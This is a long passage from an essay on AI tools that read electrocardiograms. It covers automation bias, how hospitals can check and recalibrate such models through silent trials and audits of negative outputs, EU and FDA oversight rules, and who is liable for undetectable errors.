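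A reader can't establish from the tracing whether an ejection fraction is 35% or 55%, however many steps they take. The scale counts the steps to an answer, so it can't rate a check that never reaches one. Lyell and Coiera's review can't show what happens when checking is impossible, because it included only studies in which participants could check the machine and do the task by hand.

An echocardiogram does give an answer and takes little mental effort from the physician who orders it, but it costs money and takes days. A physician might skip it for reasons unrelated to mental overload, such as a waiting list or a patient who can't take time off work. Lyell and Coiera suggest reducing automation bias by reducing mental load, but that wouldn't shorten the waiting list. When ECG age is read as biological age, neither mental effort nor a further test can check it.

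Hondrich and Ruschemeier's proposal fits these outputs better than automation bias does. They argue that checking depends on the system, the user and the circumstances, and that the weakest of the three limits how well an output can be checked. A motivated cardiologist with plenty of time still can't check an AI's report of low ejection fraction on the tracing, but she can check it with an echocardiogram if her hospital offers one the same afternoon.

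The difference between a hard check and an impossible one may not matter much to a physician, who may accept both kinds of output without thinking when she is tired. But it matters for judging her, because she can be at fault for skipping a check only if the check was possible.

### Prescribing with a drug reference at hand

Two analyses of a prescribing experiment show what a usable check contributes. For *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 senior medical students in Australia to prescribe drugs for nine imaginary patients. One drug on each patient's list was dangerous for that patient. The students could look up any drug in a built-in reference, and the researchers told them to believe the reference if it conflicted with the software's alerts.

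The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of cases without alerts and in 8% when the software correctly flagged it. When the software failed to flag it and falsely flagged a safe drug, they missed the dangerous drug in 78% of cases and left out the safe one in 64%.

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera then examined which reference pages the students had opened (*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, 2019). The table shows how often the students made a mistake about a drug when they had looked it up and when they had not.

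| Mistake | Looked the drug up | Did not look it up |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous drug, no software | 35.4% | 57.5% |
| Missed the dangerous drug, wrong software | 45.9% | 82.8% |
| Left out the safe drug after a false alert | 45.9% | 82.8% |

(The last two rows match by coincidence.)

Students also looked up the dangerous drug less often when the software failed to flag it (15% of cases) than when they had no software (47%). The missing alert may have reassured them, or the false alert about another drug may have distracted them.

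Less checking doesn't account for all of the harm. If the students had looked up the dangerous drug as often with wrong software as they did without software, and had made mistakes at the rates in the table, they would have missed it in about 65% of cases instead of 77%, still far more than the 47% without software. (These figures exclude cases in which the researchers interrupted the students.) Some students opened the right page and still made the mistake, which researchers call "looking but not seeing". The students also chose what to look up, so those who looked up the drug may have been more careful or already suspicious.

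The experiment gives little support to the idea that harder checks produce more automation bias. The students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference when a patient needed eight drugs instead of three, but the software caused about as many errors in both cases. In a separate analysis, students who missed dangerous drugs had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught them. If the difficulty of a check doesn't reliably predict errors when people can do the check, it is a poor basis for predicting what they will do when no check is possible.

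### Which findings carry over

Newer research on AI doesn't fill this gap. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants. It defines automation bias as favoring a machine's recommendation over one's own judgment even when contradictory and more accurate information is available. But the review also included studies of "over-reliance" and did not require that participants could check the output, so its overall conclusions can't show whether people behave differently when they can't check it.

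Romeo and Conti found that explanations of an AI system's output often fail to improve decisions, and can increase misplaced trust among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. They recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the output independently. For a low-ejection-fraction output, the explanation would have to direct the physician to the patient's record or an echocardiogram, because the physician can't verify the output by looking more closely at the tracing.

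Some earlier findings probably still apply, because they don't depend on the physician being able to check the output. The best example is that a named diagnosis can influence treatment. In Southern and Arnsten's trial, a false computer reading changed the treatment that residents recommended without clearly changing how they read the tracing. A result of "low ejection fraction" could also influence treatment, perhaps more strongly, because the physician has no reading of her own to compare it with.

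The tendency of less expert users to defer more probably carries over too. In Dratsch's mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the others. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that moderately experienced readers did almost as badly as beginners, with 24.8% of their ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong. But the radiologists could see the mammogram, while experienced cardiologists can't see a low ejection fraction on a tracing much better than anyone else, so their skill at reading tracings should protect them less. Knowing the patient and the disease may protect them more. Experience doesn't always help, though. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Mosier's team in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

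Dratsch's team also made the first ten suggestions correct to give their invented product a good reputation. An AI-ECG model could gain an undeserved good reputation in much the same way, because physicians rarely find out about the patients it missed.

Error rates from the older experiments don't carry over to outputs that no human can check on the tracing. In the Brno experiment, cardiology fellows accepted 31% of wrong diagnoses that the tracing contradicted. No equivalent figure exists for AI predictions of low ejection fraction, because a physician who "accepts" a false positive by ordering an echocardiogram has done the right thing. Researchers would have to count something else, such as treatments started without an echocardiogram.

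Advice to look at the tracing again is also unlikely to help, and may produce a false confirmation. In another of Skitka's experiments, participants had perfect gauges on the screen, but neither an instruction to verify every prompt nor the word "Verify" beside each one reduced their errors. A second crew member didn't help either. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced the number of false instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but had no effect on how many events they missed.

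That kind of teaching might work for AI-ECG outputs if it described the errors physicians can avoid. A physician who knows that about seven in ten positive outputs were wrong in Carter's study has a reason to order a scan before she prescribes anything, but a general warning to be vigilant gives her no specific step to take.

### Errors that the older studies did not count

Outputs that physicians can't check on the tracing create opportunities for at least three errors that experiments on visible features could easily miss.

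Taking a score for a diagnosis means treating a positive output as proof of the disease. A physician does this if she writes "heart failure" in the record on the day of the ECG. Even if she also orders an echocardiogram and it is normal, the diagnosis can stay in the record, as wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation did in Bogun's study.

Skipping the reference test means letting the output replace a test that is available and worth doing. A physician can make this mistake even if she understands the probabilities. She might know that most positive outputs for hidden atrial fibrillation are wrong, but still prescribe an anticoagulant "to be safe" and never arrange monitoring. A physician who decides against a scan for a dying patient hasn't made this mistake, because the scan wasn't worth doing.

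Taking a negative output as reassurance means letting it lower suspicion more than the evidence supports. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that automation bias seems strongest when a machine labels a case normal. This fits the prescribing experiment's finding that students looked up the dangerous drug only a third as often when the software failed to flag it.

All three are mistakes even if the output is right. Experiments on automation bias usually measure errors made when the machine is wrong. If half the outputs were right, these experiments would record starting heart-failure drugs without a scan as a success half the time.

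### Four patients

The following invented cases show where the concept still works.

A 70-year-old man has a positive output for low ejection fraction, but his record contains an echocardiogram from nine days ago with an ejection fraction of 60%. He has had no new symptoms since. If his physician starts treatment without opening the record, she shows automation bias in the original sense, because the output was wrong and the evidence was easy to check. Jovchevski and colleagues would call this weak automation bias and compare it to negligence. If she reads the scan report but treats him anyway because she trusts the software more, they would call it strong automation bias. If she reads the report and disregards the output, she has made no error. If he had had chest pain last night, she would have good reason to repeat the scan, since the old result might no longer hold.

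A 55-year-old woman new to the clinic has no symptoms, no earlier tests and an unremarkable tracing, but the AI output is positive. The physician orders an echocardiogram, which shows a normal ejection fraction of 57%. The output was wrong, but the physician made no error, because she had no evidence against it and used it only to decide whether to look further. If she had started drugs without this reference test, she would have mistaken a score for a diagnosis. Calling that automation bias would stretch the concept, because there was no evidence against the output before the scan.

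A 66-year-old woman is breathless when she lies flat and has swollen ankles. The AI output is negative for low ejection fraction, so her physician cancels the echocardiogram he had planned, but her ejection fraction is 30%. This is automation bias, specifically an omission error, because the physician already had evidence from her symptoms and stopped using it.

The published accuracy figures might have misled him. In Carter's study, only 1.6% of patients with negative outputs had a low ejection fraction, but only 7.9% of all the patients did. Suppose that 30% of patients with symptoms like hers have a low ejection fraction, and that the software is as sensitive and specific for them as it was in the study. Of 1,000 such patients, about 632 would have a negative output, and 47 of those would have a low ejection fraction. Her risk after the negative output would be about 7%, more than four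 times the study's 1.6%. A scan would be worthwhile if missing a low ejection fraction is at least 13 times as bad as doing an unnecessary scan.

If the patient had no symptoms and no other reason for a scan, missing the same disease would not have been the physician's error. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it is much more reliable than people at a task people cannot verify.

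A healthy 45-year-old man who runs marathons gets an ECG age of 57. His physician tells him that his heart has aged 12 years too fast and that he should stop running. Nobody can show that the output is wrong as a measure of biological age, so the case doesn't meet the first condition for automation bias. The physician still made an error, because she gave the number a meaning that the evidence doesn't support and based her advice on it. She would have made no error if she had told him that the number's meaning was uncertain and measured his blood pressure.

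### The case for a wider definition

Some researchers would call all of these errors automation bias. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define the term as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. They note that people may ignore contradictory information, but their definition doesn't require that any be present. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a related tradition that attributes automation bias to overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's abilities justify. They still call an error automation bias only when there was contradicting evidence.

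The wider definition has advantages. A patient who takes an unnecessary drug is harmed just as much whether or not her record contained a normal scan. Under the narrow definition, a company could also eliminate automation bias by selling software whose mistakes nobody can detect. That definition is a bad guide for regulators because it makes uncheckable software look safer than checkable software.

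But "over-reliance" needs a standard for how much reliance is too much. When the instruments contradict the machine, they provide that standard. Without them, someone has to work out how often the output is right in similar patients and how much harm each possible mistake would do. Judging reliance by results alone doesn't work. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The experts replaced their own estimate with a contradictory AI estimate 67 times, which improved the result in 29 cases and worsened it in 38. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, but that count grades reliance by its outcome, a standard Fok and Weld argue against.

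Jovchevski and colleagues have a stronger example, in which a loan officer judges an applicant creditworthy, though without much confidence, and a scoring system gives the opposite result. The officer knows that the system's data include few people with irregular incomes like this applicant's, but he defers to the score because the system has usually been right. He has no proof that the score is wrong, but he has a reason to doubt it. A physician would be in the same position if she knew that an AI-ECG model performed poorly on recordings from her clinic's machine. She would have a reason to doubt the model's output even if nothing she knew about the patient contradicted it.

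It is most useful to keep both terms. Over-reliance can mean any reliance on an output beyond what the evidence for it supports, and automation bias can mean the cases in which the user also neglected available information that contradicted the output. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A hospital can reduce automation bias by displaying the patient's latest ejection fraction beside the output. If the patient has never had a scan, there is no ejection fraction to display, and the physician needs to know how often positive outputs are wrong and to have a quick way to order the scan.

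### An experiment to decide what transfers

Whether physicians search less when nobody can check an output is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle. An experiment could give physicians realistic cases and record what they look for, order and prescribe.

Each physician would judge 20 cases based on real patients who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within a week of each other. The researchers would randomly assign physicians to see the cases with or without AI outputs. Some records would contain a recent normal scan, one click away, and others would contain nothing useful. Physicians could order an echocardiogram and get the real result, but only for six of the 20 patients, so each order would leave fewer for the others.

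Half of the outputs would concern low ejection fraction, and half would concern atrial fibrillation during the recording, which a physician can confirm or reject on the tracing. The researchers would give both kinds of output the same accuracy and tell the physicians what it was. Otherwise, any difference between the two kinds might reflect how often they were right rather than whether physicians could check them.

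The main measure would be how often physicians opened the part of the record that contradicted a wrong output. If those shown an output opened it less often than those not shown one, and the drop was similar for both kinds of output, the old account of automation bias would still apply well. If they opened it just as often but prescribed more drugs, the influence of a named diagnosis would be the better explanation. If they opened it more often for low ejection fraction because they knew the tracing couldn't help them, the older studies would overstate the danger for outputs of this kind.

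Half of the physicians given AI outputs would also receive an instruction to re-examine the tracing before deciding. The instruction might reduce errors about visible atrial fibrillation. It should make little difference for low ejection fraction, where it would be harmful if it made physicians more confident without making them more accurate.

The experiment would need a few hundred physicians for its main comparison. Suppose 60% of physicians without an output open the old scan report and 45% of those with one do. If each physician contributed one case, about 170 physicians in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Using several cases per physician would reduce the number of physicians needed. Testing the instruction, or whether the effect differs between the two kinds of output, would require more physicians.

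## Checking the software instead of the single result

A physician can't confirm a low-ejection-fraction output by rereading the tracing, but she can often tell whether the recording was good enough to analyze. Her hospital can measure how often the outputs are right among its own patients, both before and after the software goes into use. These checks don't verify the output for an individual patient, but they give the physician grounds for acting on it or refusing to.

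### Checks on the recording

The recording has to belong to the right patient, and the model has to be designed for that kind of patient. The FDA cleared Anumana's low-ejection-fraction software for adults at risk of heart failure, but not for recordings with a paced rhythm, in which a pacemaker triggers the beats. Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-AF* (2024) reproduces the agency's summary for a model that looks for signs of atrial fibrillation within the next 12 months. Patients must be at least 65, with no pacemaker and no heart surgery in the past 30 days. The software checks the signal quality and can return "unclassifiable". But it receives only the ECG and the patient's age and sex, so someone has to check the medical record for recent surgery.

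Misplaced electrodes are harder to notice, though some leave signs on the tracing. Swapping the right arm and right leg cables, for example, makes lead II almost flat, according to *Simulating Arbitrary Electrode Reversals in Standard 12-Lead ECG*. That paper also cites a hospital program that used training and technical changes to cut cable swaps from 4.8% of recordings to 1.2%. Hospitals can't rely on the ECG machine to catch these errors. In *A Study of the Frequency of Lead Reversal*, the machine recognized none of the tracings that human readers agreed had misplaced leads.

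*Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) tested how mix-ups of the four limb cables affect a network that detects an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The study simulated the mix-ups by rearranging the leads in 681 recordings. The AUC was 0.97 with the cables in the right place and never fell below 0.89 with the simulated mix-ups.

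Simulated muscle noise, of the kind a tense or shivering patient produces, had a larger effect on the positive outputs, lowering specificity from 94.0% to 84.7%. False positives among the 583 patients without the condition rose from about 35 to about 89, and the positive predictive value fell from 72% to 51%. The team did not test misplaced chest electrodes, and several of its members work for the software's maker.

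In *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026) moved the chest electrodes. They used a commercial ECG machine that rates the chance of hidden atrial fibrillation as low, middle-low, middle-high or high. The rating changed by at least two levels in 5 of 30 people when the electrodes were one rib space too high, and in 7 when they were one space too low.

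However, it also changed that much in 4 of the 30 when the team put everything back in the standard position and repeated the recording about 15 minutes after the first. With so few people, the difference between 4 and 7 is weak evidence that electrode position matters.

More worryingly, the ratings often varied between good recordings of the same patient. The team compared two recordings made within four minutes of each other in 149 patients. The rating stayed the same in 49%, moved by one level in 46% and by two levels in 5%. One 63-year-old man's rating went from middle-high to low. When the researchers reanalyzed 60 stored recordings, every rating was unchanged, so the variation came from the recordings and not from the software.

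A physician can therefore repeat the ECG to check whether the rating is consistent. If it drops by two levels in four minutes, she has good reason not to rely much on either result, though she still won't know which was more accurate. Hamada and colleagues suggest averaging several ratings or using the worst one, but they haven't tested whether either method improves accuracy.

Differences in ECG equipment can also affect a model's performance, but they don't always. *Generalizability of electrocardiographic artificial intelligence* reports that models developed on recordings from one company's ECG system worked on recordings from another's. But the Stanford network did much worse in the UK Biobank, possibly because of the machines. A hospital can't predict how well a model will work there, so it needs to test the model on its own recordings.

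### A silent trial

In a silent trial, the hospital runs the model on its patients' ECGs without showing anyone the outputs. NewYork-Presbyterian did this with EchoNext for eight months. A hospital that wanted to test a low-ejection-fraction model could proceed as follows:

1. Write down what counts as a correct output, such as an ejection fraction of 40% or less on an echocardiogram within 30 days.
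2. Run the model on every eligible ECG, and store the output with the date, the ECG machine and the software version.
3. Match the outputs to the echocardiograms that physicians order in the meantime.
4. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, overall and for each type of machine and each clinic.
5. Decide, against limits set in advance, whether to switch the model on.

Hiding the outputs from physicians matters because physicians who saw them would order more scans for patients with positive outputs. The scanned patients would then no longer be the ones physicians would have chosen without the software.

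A silent trial covers only patients who have a scan. They are sicker on average than patients who don't, so the trial can overstate how often positive outputs would be right in a general clinic. The hospital can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of the remaining patients for a scan.

### EchoNext-Mini at another hospital

If the model gives probabilities, the hospital can also check its calibration by grouping patients with similar predictions. It then compares each group's average prediction with the percentage of patients in that group whose scans showed the condition. If only 60 of 500 patients (12%) with predictions of about 20% have the condition, the model overestimates the risk in that range.

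Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, carried out such a check on EchoNext-Mini, a publicly available relative of EchoNext. Its developers at Columbia released it with 100,000 ECGs from their own patients. Otabor's team applied it, without retraining, to 45,878 patients in a database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Each patient had an ECG followed by an echocardiogram, typically two days later. (This is the study that Isleyen and Bulut criticized for accepting scans up to a year after the ECG.)

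The model ranked patients almost as well in Boston as at Columbia. Its AUC for structural heart disease as a whole was 0.79 in Boston, compared with 0.82 on Columbia's test recordings. The average predicted probability was 44.4%, and 47.2% of the patients had the disease.

The model's probabilities for specific conditions were far too high. It gave an average probability of 39.9% for an ejection fraction of 45% or less, but only 16.0% of the patients had one that low. For all 11 specific conditions, giving every patient the average risk would have been more accurate than using the model's probabilities.

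The same model made the same kind of error on Columbia's own test recordings, so the move to Boston didn't cause it. Otabor and colleagues found a likely cause in the network's last step, which adds a constant for each condition. This constant should be strongly negative for a rare condition, but all the constants were close to zero, although some conditions were more than 60 times as common as others in the training data.

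The team tried two ways of correcting the probabilities. The first, which needs no local echocardiograms, multiplies the model's odds by the odds of the condition in the training recordings. Suppose the model gives a patient a 60% probability of low ejection fraction, and 20% of the training recordings came from people with the condition. The odds are 1.5 and 0.25, which multiply to 0.375, so the corrected probability is 27%.

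The second correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the logarithm of the model's odds by one number and adds another, with both numbers chosen to fit the results from local scans. Otabor and colleagues fitted the two numbers on four-fifths of the patients and tested them on the remaining fifth, then rotated the groups until each fifth had served as the test group.

| Condition | Patients who had it | Average prediction as released | After correction from training data | After correction from local scans | AUC |
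|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 47.2% | 44.4% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 0.79 |
| Low ejection fraction | 16.0% | 39.9% | 21.6% | 16.0% | 0.84 |
| Thickened heart wall | 22.4% | 41.9% | 21.1% | 22.4% | 0.68 |
| Aortic stenosis | 5.1% | 40.4% | 4.6% | 5.1% | 0.78 |
| Weak right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | 11.3% | 5.8% | 0.84 |
| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.77 |

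The first correction removed most of the error, which helps hospitals that can't collect thousands of scans. But the corrected estimates overstated the risk of low ejection fraction by about a third and put the risk of a weak right ventricle at twice its actual level, so local scans were still useful.

Recalibration can't make a model better at distinguishing patients who have a condition from those who don't. The model remained poor at detecting a thickened heart wall even as its average prediction became more accurate. The corrected probabilities also apply only to patients like those in the study, all of whom physicians had already sent for an echocardiogram. In a screening program where 2% of people have a low ejection fraction, the probabilities would again be much too high.

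The measured accuracy also depends on the quality of the reference data. When an echocardiogram report didn't mention a condition, Otabor's team assumed the patient didn't have it, as the original developers had. For a leaking aortic valve, this gave an AUC of 0.73. When they used only reports that graded the valve, the AUC fell to 0.63. They think the true figure lies between the two. A hospital that copied the method without checking how its own staff fill in reports could badly misjudge the software's accuracy.

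Hospitals that buy a finished product may not be able to do most of this. Anumana's software returns "Low LVEF Detected", "Low LVEF Not Detected" or "Error" (LVEF is left ventricular ejection fraction). The Tempus model calculates what its maker calls an "uncalibrated risk score" but reports only whether the risk is increased. Without the scores, a hospital can count right and wrong outputs, but only the maker can recalibrate the model or move the cut-off.

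### Choosing a different threshold

A hospital that does have the scores can choose its own cut-off. If missing a low ejection fraction is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a scan is worthwhile for any patient whose probability of having one is above 10%.

This works only with calibrated probabilities. In the example with 20% of training recordings positive, a released score of 10% corresponds to a corrected probability of less than 3%. A hospital that applied the 10% rule to the released scores would scan many people whose risk was too low to justify a scan. It would need a cut-off of about 31% on the released scores to select the patients it wanted.

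A hospital can also start from the number of scans it can do. In the Boston data, scanning the 10% of patients with the highest scores for structural heart disease would have found 19% of those with disease, and 90% of the scans would have been positive. Scanning the top 30% would have found half of those with disease. By my calculation from those figures, about 73% of the extra scans would have been positive.

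 Those yields would be much lower in a general clinic, where far fewer people have the disease.

Whichever approach the hospital takes, it should choose the cut-off using one group of patients and test it on another. A cut-off usually performs better on the patients used to choose it than on others.

### Auditing the negative outputs

A model that passes its first tests can still get worse if the hospital buys new ECG machines or the maker changes the software. The FDA allows Anumana to update its model under a plan agreed in advance if the new version's measured sensitivity and specificity are at least as high as the old one's. The company has to show this in a study at several centers, but that doesn't guarantee the same result at every hospital.

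Physicians usually scan patients with positive outputs, so a hospital can easily track how many of those outputs are right. That figure can stay the same while the model misses far more patients. The table compares two imaginary hospitals, each with 10,000 patients. The first gets the results expected from the 2019 Mayo network if 2% of patients have a low ejection fraction.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
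|---|---|---|
| Positive outputs | 1,574 | 1,574 |
| Correct positive outputs | 173 (11%) | 173 (11%) |
| Negative outputs | 8,426 | 8,426 |
| Missed cases | 27 | 135 |
| Missed cases per 1,000 negative outputs | 3 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 56% |

If both hospitals scan only patients with positive outputs, their records will look identical. They also have to scan a random sample of patients with negative outputs to discover the difference. Scans that physicians order for other reasons are not a substitute, because those patients are more likely to be ill.

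Suppose each hospital scans a random tenth of these patients. The first would expect to find about 3 missed cases and the second about 13 or 14. Each must multiply its count by ten to estimate the total. If the first hospital skipped this step, it would calculate a sensitivity of 98% instead of about 86%.

Missed cases are hard to find because they are rare. If 3 in 1,000 patients with negative outputs have a low ejection fraction, the chance of finding at least one in n scans is 1 − 0.997ⁿ.

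| Negative outputs scanned | Chance of finding at least one missed case |
|---|---|
| 100 | 26% |
| 300 | 59% |
| 500 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 95% |

A hospital that scans 100 patients and finds no missed cases has learned very little about how often they occur. Even 1,000 scans give only a rough estimate. If they reveal three missed cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.7 per 1,000. Measuring the rate to within 1 per 1,000 would take about 11,500 scans, more than most hospitals could justify.

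A hospital can usually detect a serious breakdown in the software by scanning a few hundred patients. Suppose it scans 300 patients with negative outputs and investigates if it finds three or more missed cases. If the true rate of missed cases is 3 per 1,000, it will raise a false alarm about 6% of the time. If the rate has risen to 16 per 1,000, it will detect the problem about 86% of the time. Several hospitals could also pool their samples, but averaging the results could hide a fault at one of them.

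Auditing a model for future atrial fibrillation requires fewer patients but more time. In the validation study for the Tempus model, physicians diagnosed atrial fibrillation within a year in about 5% of patients with negative results, and the model had flagged only 31% of the patients who developed it. A hospital would need to follow 59 patients with negative results for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one missed case. ECG age cannot be audited this way as a measure of biological age, because nobody can say which outputs were wrong.

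### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard an output or stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly names. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

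Under the EU's AI Act, AI-ECG software counts as high-risk if medical-device law requires an outside body to assess it, as Allgårdh and colleagues explain. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products won't apply until August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The law firm Freshfields lists medical devices among those products. Most of the Act's rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the technical standards for high-risk systems weren't ready. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the National Law Review reports that the changes took effect on July 27.

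A physician can meet some of these requirements for a low-ejection-fraction output. She can learn that most positive outputs are wrong in patients like hers, and she is free to disregard any of them. But that freedom is of limited use if she can't tell which outputs to override. She can't spot a malfunction from one patient's result, because a wrong output looks just like a right one, but the hospital can spot it by auditing many results. Article 14 therefore makes much more sense for these models if oversight includes the people who run the audit, not only the physician who reads the output.

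### The American test of independent review

US law deals more directly with whether a professional can check the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software doesn't count as a medical device, so FDA doesn't regulate it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software*, reissued on January 29, 2026, explains the four conditions that such software must meet. The fourth is that the maker intends professionals to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it for a diagnosis or treatment decision.

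This test does not apply to AI-ECG models because the first condition already excludes them. That condition rules out software that analyzes a signal or pattern from the body, and the guidance gives the ECG waveform as an example. Any program that analyzes the waveform for a medical purpose is therefore a device, whether or not a physician can check its results. This includes the older programs, even when they print a voltage that a physician can measure with a ruler.

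If the fourth condition did apply, the answer would depend on what "the basis" means. The law firm Frier Levitt says the FDA recommends that makers describe the intended patients, the required inputs, and how they developed and validated the algorithm. A maker could supply all of that for a neural network. A physician could then judge whether the model generally works in patients like hers, but she still couldn't follow how it got its output from a particular tracing.

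The FDA's clearances give physicians more practical guidance, which they can follow even though they can't verify the output. Anumana's clearance says clinicians should combine the output with their own judgment, and a negative result should not rule out further tests in a high-risk patient. The Tempus summary says nobody should use a result to direct treatment for atrial fibrillation, including anticoagulants.

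### Who answers for an undetectable error

Neither the human-oversight article nor the FDA's test settles who is to blame when a wrong output harms a patient. Suppose the software wrongly gives a negative output for a man with mild breathlessness, and nothing on the tracing reveals the mistake. His physician reasonably decides against a scan, and the man later collapses with a failing heart.

The case for holding the physician responsible is that she knows the patient and makes the final decision. She can notice symptoms that don't fit the output and order a scan even when the software doesn't recommend one. Some of the Stockholm physicians who spoke to Allgårdh and colleagues insisted that clinicians must keep ultimate responsibility. If they don't, a patient may find that everyone involved blames someone else. A physician who must answer for the outcome also has a strong reason to look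 for evidence that the output is wrong.

That reason doesn't apply when there is no contrary evidence to find. A physician who feared blame for every undetectable error could protect herself only by scanning everyone or refusing to use the software. Signing the output, even as she would sign a laboratory result, doesn't give her the information she lacked.

The hospital can better prevent many of these errors because it chooses the model and the ECG machines, trains the technicians and holds the records needed for an audit. In *Turning ECG Data into Actionable Insight with AI*, Awasthi (2026) writes that health systems have to decide "who owns oversight" before they adopt these tools. The point is sound, though Awasthi is a vice president at Anumana, which benefits if that duty falls on its customers.

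The maker, unlike the hospital, chooses the training data and the cut-off, and it knows what each update changed. If its software reports only positive or negative, without a probability, the hospital can't check calibration. But the maker can't see when a technician in a clinic places the electrodes too low. A wrong output also doesn't prove that the product is defective if the maker has disclosed how often such outputs are wrong.

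The fairest approach is to ask who could reasonably have prevented the particular error.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The physician prescribed an anticoagulant on the strength of an unconfirmed output | The physician |
| She canceled a scan despite clear symptoms of heart failure | The physician |
| Technicians regularly misplaced the electrodes | The hospital |
| The model missed many patients after a change of ECG machines, and nobody audited it | The hospital, and the maker if it knew of the problem |
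| An update made the model worse for a group of patients whom the maker had not tested | The maker |
| The output was wrong although everyone had done the recommended checks | Perhaps nobody |

The last row is the hardest for the patient, who has suffered the same harm but has nobody to blame. A compensation scheme that doesn't require proof of fault would help him more than a search for a culprit. Nobody can decide which row applies without knowing what happened. The hospital should keep the original recording, the software version, the output and a note of what the physician saw, because a later version of the model might give a different output for the same tracing.
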